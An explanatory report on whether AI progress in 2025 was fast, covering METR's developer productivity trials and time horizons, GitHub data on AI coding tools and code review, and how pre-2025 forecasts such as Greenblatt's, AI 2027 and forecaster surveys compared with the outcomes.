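Automatic scoring accounts for much of the gap between the time horizons and the trial. METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour. If success falls with task length at the average rate in METR's suite, that horizon implies a success rate of about 43 percent on 1.3-hour tasks, close to the agent's actual 38 percent. The horizon was a fair guide to whether the agent's code would work, even in a large real project, but a poor one to whether a maintainer would accept it, because the automatic tests ignored documentation and style. This evidence comes from only 18 tasks. METR chose them because they had good tests, and such tasks may have clearer instructions than most.

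But poor code from an agent can't by itself explain why the developers got slower, since they could have ignored the AI. Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers overused it because they wrongly believed it was helping. They weren't wrong about every task, though, since AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the largest time savings.

Screen recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed show that developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing, cleaning up and waiting take about 15 of the 119 minutes, not counting time spent on prompts. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than without AI, but evidently didn't save enough to make up for the extra work. They accepted fewer than 44 percent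 of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an AI solution before deleting it all.

Moderate evidence supports the idea that the developers knew their code too well to need help. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before, and on tasks for which they needed no reference material. It could be valuable on unfamiliar work. One developer who was using Git hooks for the first time thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

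Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of 30 million code contributions that seems to contradict this, because the productivity gains went to experienced programmers. But an experienced programmer can still be new to a project. The trial's developers were experienced programmers who also knew their projects well, so its results can't show how AI affects a veteran working on unfamiliar code.

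The evidence on unwritten standards is weaker. Developers told Becker and colleagues that the models lacked knowledge nobody had written down, such as the need to keep a particular line of code for compatibility with older software. The agent's faults fit this explanation only partly, because both projects in the August study were well documented and the agent could have looked up at least some of the rules it broke.

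The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself, because the study randomized only whether developers could use AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes using recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. They consider outdated models an unlikely cause, since the developers mostly used what were then frontier models.

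### Usefulness at one date

METR's trial measured how useful AI was to one group of developers in early 2025. It couldn't measure a rate of progress, because there was no earlier trial with similar people and tasks to compare it with. Becker and colleagues cite an older experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster with AI, but those programmers were writing a very basic web server. The difference between the tasks is a far more likely explanation for the conflicting results than AI going from a great help to a hindrance while the models improved.

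The trial is also limited as evidence in the argument about GPT-5, because developers did most of the tasks in February and March, before the release of o3 or Claude Opus 4. METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in a specific setting. As with GDPval, a better model can still slow people down, so the developers' slowdown at one date is compatible with either fast AI progress or none.

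METR's study of maintainers covers several dates, from mid-2024 to September 2025. The share of solutions that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. This gives some support to the view that models improved faster at what a computer can check. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that had set records, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

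Even a reliable difference in percentage-point gains would be ambiguous. Suppose maintainers always merge half of the solutions that pass. If the share that passes rises from 40 to 70 percent, the share they merge rises from 20 to 35 percent. The merged share gains 15 percentage points while the passing share gains 30, but both grow by 75 percent.

### The second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

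The ratio of time taken with AI to time taken without it was 1.19 for the 16 developers in the first trial and 0.82 for the ten who returned for the second, a fall of about 31 percent. If the errors in the two trials are independent, the 95% interval for that fall is roughly 5 to 50 percent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure includes six developers who didn't return.

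The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to risk having to do a tedious task without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI would have saved the most time.

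The tasks that developers did submit had other problems. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Some developers ran agents in the background while doing other work, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to gauge the effect of the missing tasks and people. Under assumptions chosen to favour large gains, it estimated a 20 percent speedup, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6 percent.

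The two trials suggest that the tools became more useful, but they can't show whether the improvement was slowing. METR would have needed a third comparable trial to detect a slowdown, because two trials give only one rate of improvement, with no second rate to compare it to.

### More code, but not as much more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covered three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

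Each generation of coding tools increased the number of commits, which are recorded sets of changes to the code. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent. Adding the first kind of agent brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding the second brought it to 180 percent. The amount of finished software increased much less.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three generations (before = 1) |
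|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These figures are compatible with METR's first trial, which measured time per task instead of the amount of code. Developers in that trial took longer with AI but wrote 47 percent more code relative to how long their tasks were expected to take. The difference in code was not statistically significant, but it shows how output can rise without saving time. AI may write longer code for the same job, and developers may divide the same work into more commits.

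Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights, is

output = ((code⁻³ + human effort⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. Better models could therefore keep producing more code with little effect on releases until they also reduced the work of reviewing it.

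*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found a bottleneck in code review at a company with a "2x" mandate for AI use. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer.

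The GitHub study is less conclusive about cause than a randomized trial, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and might, for example, have started using an agent just as a project got busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to coding tools without AI, and by confirming that adopters had not been pulling ahead of other developers before they adopted the tools. They could judge the quality of the software only indirectly, and they had no data on programs that companies build for internal use.

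They also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

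## Did progress in 2025 match forecasts made beforehand?

People who called GPT-5 disappointing were comparing it with what they had expected, which is hard to establish after a release. Forecasts written beforehand set a standard for what counts as fast or slow progress. They also let readers distinguish a missed expectation from a slowdown. If a measure has doubled every year and a forecaster expects it to quadruple in the next, another doubling would prove the forecast wrong even though the growth rate hadn't changed.

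*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends testing forecasters on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn whose longer-range forecasts deserve trust. Several people and groups made roughly this kind of forecast about 2025.

### Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for GPT-5

In the weeks before GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research predicted its 50% time horizon. He started from o3's horizon of about an hour and a half and expected GPT-5 to come out four months after o3. On METR's faster trend, horizons doubled every four months, which gave three hours. He then lowered his median forecast to 2.75 hours, partly because Claude Opus 4 had done worse than he expected and partly because he suspected that METR's tasks might understate long horizons.

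Greenblatt saw good reasons why 2025 might bring unusually fast progress, such as the small amount of compute that companies had so far used for reinforcement learning. He said a horizon of more than six hours, two doublings beyond o3's, would support this view if other measures were consistent with it, while a result below the trend would be strong evidence against it. He gave no threshold for "below trend", and warned that the difference between a two-hour and a three-hour horizon is hard to measure.

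| Standard | 50% horizon for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| No improvement on o3 | 1 h 32 min |
| Doubling every seven months from o3 | About 2 h 15 min |
| METR's estimate | 2 h 17 min |
| METR's estimate without failures caused by faulty tasks | 2 h 41 min |
| Greenblatt's median forecast | 2 h 45 min |
| Greenblatt's threshold for far above trend | More than 6 h |

METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 17 percent below Greenblatt's median. At one doubling every four months, that gap is about a month of progress. METR's confidence interval includes his median but not his six-hour threshold, so the result was evidence against very fast progress.

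Excluding failures caused by faulty tasks brings GPT-5's time horizon almost exactly to Greenblatt's median forecast. But he started from o3's ordinary estimate, so GPT-5's ordinary estimate is the fairer comparison. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger task suite, also allows a check of the forecast. It puts o3's horizon at 121 minutes. Doubling that and reducing it by the same proportion as Greenblatt did gives 222 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 214 for GPT-5.

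METR's August result of 2 hours 17 minutes was slightly disappointing compared with Greenblatt's forecast, but METR said it was near the upper edge of its own earlier forecasts.

After GPT-5's release, Greenblatt reviewed the year so far in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He wrote that very fast progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. He put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By this measure, progress in 2025 was about 50 percent faster than the historical rate, but he had expected somewhat more. He also thought the data could reflect a single jump with o3, followed by a return to roughly the historical rate.

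He then forecast a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years, which implies that the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.56 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November. By METR's January figures, it grew by a factor of 2.1 on the original suite, which is faster than he forecast, and 1.5 on the larger one, which is very close to his forecast.

### *AI 2027*'s predictions for mid-2025

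In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland expected slower progress, so progress could be slower than in the scenario without surprising all of its authors.

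The scenario included scores on two benchmarks for mid-2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for mid-2025 | Result in August 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 80.9% by the end of 2025 |
| OSWorld | 65% | 60% | 70% on 3 October |

The OSWorld forecast was at most a few months too early. The best score was 38 percent when the forecast was published, so models had made about four fifths of the predicted gain by early August. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's developers changed most of its tasks in July. The October result also came from software that ran GPT-5 ten times on each task.

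The size of the error in the SWE-bench forecast depends on which scores one compares. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) describes the forecast as remarkably close, based on scores of 80 percent for Opus 4.1 in August and 82 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Anthropic's main score for Opus 4.1 was 74.5 percent, so these higher figures probably come from making several attempts at each problem and selecting one. The next table shows progress from three starting points.

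| Scores compared | Score in April | Score by August | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score used by the AI Futures Project | 72% | 74.5% | 13 points | 2.5 points | 19% |
| One attempt per problem | 62.4% | 74.5% | 22.6 points | 12.1 points | 54% |
| Several attempts per problem | 70.3% | 80.2% | 14.7 points | 9.9 points | 67% |

Models fell short of the forecast in every row, but by much less when the testing conditions matched those of the forecast. A forecast of "85 percent" is precise only if it also specifies how many attempts a model gets.

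### How the authors graded their scenario

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, so a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months. The group judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace, including its prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

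The 65 percent figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. But seven of the 15 were about compute, and the authors did not want compute to dominate the result.

The individual measures varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than forecast. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's underlying forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

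The speedup that AI gives to AI research also got a low grade. AI Futures Project had set its starting estimate before METR published its trial with experienced programmers. In a reply to a reader, it said that this estimate was too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The low grade therefore partly reflects an error in the starting estimate, so 65 percent somewhat understates the year's progress.

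In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. But this grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, so the higher figure doesn't reflect a better assessment of the 2025 benchmark forecasts.

### Forecasters who expected less

AI progress was much faster than participants predicted in a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The 169 participants included experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

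| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event with a 2.3 percent probability should happen about once in 43 cases, so the gold medal alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly wrong. Four unlikely results in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they are not independent, because rapid general progress makes all of them more likely. The participants were not too cautious about technology in general, as they expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world achieved.

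Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in earlier years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, covering 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts predicted smaller gains on benchmarks such as MATH than occurred, and superforecasters predicted smaller gains still.

These errors show that progress over several years was faster than expected, but not that progress in 2025 was fast. Models had saturated MMLU before 2025, and Google DeepMind had already reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad. A forecaster in January 2025 would have had good reason to give gold a much higher probability than people did in 2022.

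The tournament's results also support using trends as a standard. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate, but still did not clearly beat that rule.

### A survey about 2025

The AI Digest's survey is a better test of what people expected from 2025 in particular. Its 421 respondents forecast the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Some responded before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and others afterwards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a baseline set by human experts, and Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity contests.

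| Benchmark | Best score after o3's announcement | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

Four of the five results were higher than the median forecast, though overall they were roughly in line with expectations. The respondents already expected rapid progress. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

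Some of the close matches involved luck or imperfect comparisons. FrontierMath's starting score came from OpenAI, while the result came from Epoch AI. Epoch's best score for o3 was only 18.7 percent. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks. OSWorld changed during the year, and about a tenth of its tasks use live websites.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the result, averaging 81 percent. This suggests that the people who gave ranges judged their uncertainty about benchmarks realistically. Respondents did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI doubts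 that this explains the whole error.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high, and *AI 2027* had also overestimated it. Some respondents had reasoned that benchmark scores usually rise quickly towards saturation once they pass the middle of the scale. Faulty problems could have slowed progress near the top, but scores above 81 percent were probably possible, because Epoch AI found that 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Epoch AI could not fully explain why the models fell short.

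Kokotajlo, lead author of a scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred, also took part in the survey. He ranked 41st of 413 forecasters, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so he was still more accurate than most respondents. Lifland, who decided how to resolve and score the questions, kept his own forecasts anonymous.

### Missed expectations and the measured trend

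Some public predictions were far bolder than any of these. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Aidan McLau's 60 percent probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Neither happened, but no trend in benchmark scores or time horizons had implied that they would, so these misses are not evidence either way about whether progress slowed.

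o3 itself had raised expectations. On FrontierMath, people who answered the AI Digest survey before its announcement predicted too low a score, while those who answered afterwards predicted one that was slightly too high. Epoch AI's author admits to having made the second mistake, after o3 had raised the best reported score from 2 percent to about 25 percent within a month or so. Anyone who expected such jumps to continue would have found 2025 slow, even if models improved as fast as they had over the preceding years.

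Progress in 2025 could therefore be slower than *AI 2027* predicted, faster than superforecasters had thought likely in 2022, and in line with METR's trend, because each comparison uses a different expected rate.
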